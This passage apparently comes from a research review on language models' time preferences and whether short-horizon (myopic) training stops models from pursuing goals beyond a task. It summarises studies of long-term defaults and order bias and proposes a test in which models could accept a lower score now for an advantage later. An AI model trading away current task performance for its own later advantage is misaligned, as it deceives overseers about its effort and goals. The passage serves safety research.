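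Other studies test language models' time preferences directly. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) gave 30 models choices between a short-term and a long-term option without saying how far ahead to look. Qwen3-4B picked the long-term option 99% of the time, regardless of the order of the options, and Claude Opus 4.7 showed a similar default. Several others, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, mostly picked whichever option came second. Averaging the two orders without comparing them could have made that look like a mild long-term preference. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) adapted experiments designed for people and found that models able to reason correctly about time preferences favored the future when deciding as an AI.

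A long-term default like Qwen3-4B's is consistent with models picking up attitudes to time from text, where patience is usually the sensible advice. But a model gives up nothing by choosing the patient answer in a questionnaire, so that choice doesn't show that it would give up reward on a task for something that happens after the task ends.

There is clearer evidence that skills can extend beyond the training horizon. Kim (2026), in *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, reports that models trained on shortened versions of tasks did better on longer versions than models trained without the shortening. Training with a short horizon therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will be incapable of long plans, and the safety of myopic training can't depend on that incapacity. Kim's result doesn't show whether goals extend in the same way. *Understanding Goal Generalisation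 in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines whether the training pipeline predicts what an agent pursues in new environments. It trained agents with more than 100 pipelines and tested each in over 250 such environments. A similar study could vary γ and check whether the agents' goals change with it.

For language models, Carlsmith's coin trade would be a more direct test. Researchers could train copies of one model with different horizons, then offer each copy a lower score on its current task in return for an advantage on a later one. If the copies trained with short horizons accepted the trade as often as the others, the shorter horizon would not have changed how far ahead they look.
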